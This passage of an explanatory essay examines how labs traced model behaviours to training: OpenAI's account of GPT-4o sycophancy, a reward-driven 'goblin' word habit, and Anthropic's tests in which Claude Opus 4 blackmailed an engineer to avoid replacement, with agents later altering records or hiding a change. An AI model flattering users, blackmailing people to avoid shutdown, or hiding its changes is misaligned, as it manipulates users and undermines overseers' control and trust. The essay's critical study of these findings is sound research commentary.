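OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes ChatGPT's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

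This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI calls it an "early assessment". Going back to the earlier version shows that the cause was in the update, but not which changes were responsible. Even three changes can be combined in eight ways, and OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model with only some of them. Before release, the model had done well in standard tests and a trial with users. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery.

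OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) offers more evidence for the origin of a stranger habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often and "gremlin" 52 percent more often. With GPT-5.4, mentions of these creatures became even more common, especially for users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins almost 80 times as often, on average, as other responses.

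OpenAI then compared answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, answers with these creatures received a higher average reward for the Nerdy style. During training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only with that prompt. OpenAI suggests that the habit spread partly because it reused model-written answers as training data. Its fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 did contain many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

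The audit identifies a reward that favored the habit, and the training records are consistent with the habit spreading. But OpenAI reports no run that repeated the training without this reward, so the evidence doesn't show how much of the increase the reward caused. Something else in training could also have raised the number of goblin mentions under both prompts.

### Anthropic on blackmail in tests

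Anthropic used fictional scenarios to test whether AI models would take harmful actions to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. In one, a model that reads company emails learns that it will soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

In the longer account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three possible origins for the behavior. The training meant to make the model helpful and harmless could have rewarded it by accident, it could have come from other parts of later training, such as training for capabilities, or it could have come from pretraining and safety training failed to remove it. They now think the third is largely responsible. Almost all of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas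 the model in the scenarios acts on its own and uses software tools.

Several experiments support this view. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of its later training on a smaller model, the rate of harmful actions fell slightly and then leveled off, which suggests that the behavior existed before safety training began. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that in that case the model relies less on the character it learned in safety training and more on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves.

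They also changed those expectations directly. They trained one copy of a pretrained model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs and then on ordinary conversations, and another copy on the conversations alone. The copy trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less. In a larger experiment, training on stories and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

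Kutasov and colleagues say that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction. Their experiments show that stories about well-behaved AIs reduce the behavior, but this doesn't establish that stories about hostile AIs caused it. To test that, they would have to remove the hostile-AI stories from the pretraining text and train again. They also don't know which property of the new stories mattered. The comparison model got no extra stories, so the effect could depend on something other than the AIs' good behavior.

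The evidence is stronger against the first of the other two origins than against the second. Kutasov and colleagues found that misbehavior kept falling during reinforcement learning, but they used only tasks that target harmlessness and none that train capabilities.

Attempts to fix the behavior gave clearer results. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on refusals in scenarios very similar to the test reduced harmful actions only from 22 to 15 percent. When the refusals also discussed the model's values, the rate fell to 3 percent. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement with a dataset about 1/28 the size, in which the model advised people facing their own ethical dilemmas. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completely avoided blackmail in the test, but the scenarios cover only some forms of misbehavior. In a later study, Anthropic describes agents that altered records or hid a change to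 a program.

### Reruns and predictions

| Behavior | Training that researchers repeated | Did anyone foresee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grokking | all of it, with different weight decay and amounts of data | not the original effect, but two related ones |
| Emergent misalignment | fine-tuning, with correct and incorrect answers | no, an accidental discovery |
| Subliminal learning | fine-tuning, with different ranks and prompts | no prediction reported |
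| Flattery in GPT-4o | none reported | no, though some testers sensed a problem |
| Goblins | none reported | no, users and employees noticed them |
| Blackmail in tests | smaller versions of later training | no prediction reported |

Only the grokking researchers repeated an entire training run from random weights, and one of their runs takes less than a billionth of the computation used to train Olmo 3 32B. The other experiments started from a pretrained model and repeated only the later training. They could test the effect of insecure code or new stories, but not whether villains or science fiction in the pretraining text had predisposed the model to the behavior. Testing that requires a new pretraining run with different text, or a smaller model that shows the same behavior.

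OpenAI found the reward that led the model to mention goblins without rerunning the training, because it had kept the model's answers and could score them again. But it had to know which words to look for. The recipe for GPT-5.1 determined how often the model would mention goblins, along with many other habits that nobody thought to check. By the time OpenAI identified the reward, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and the new model mentioned goblins even more often.
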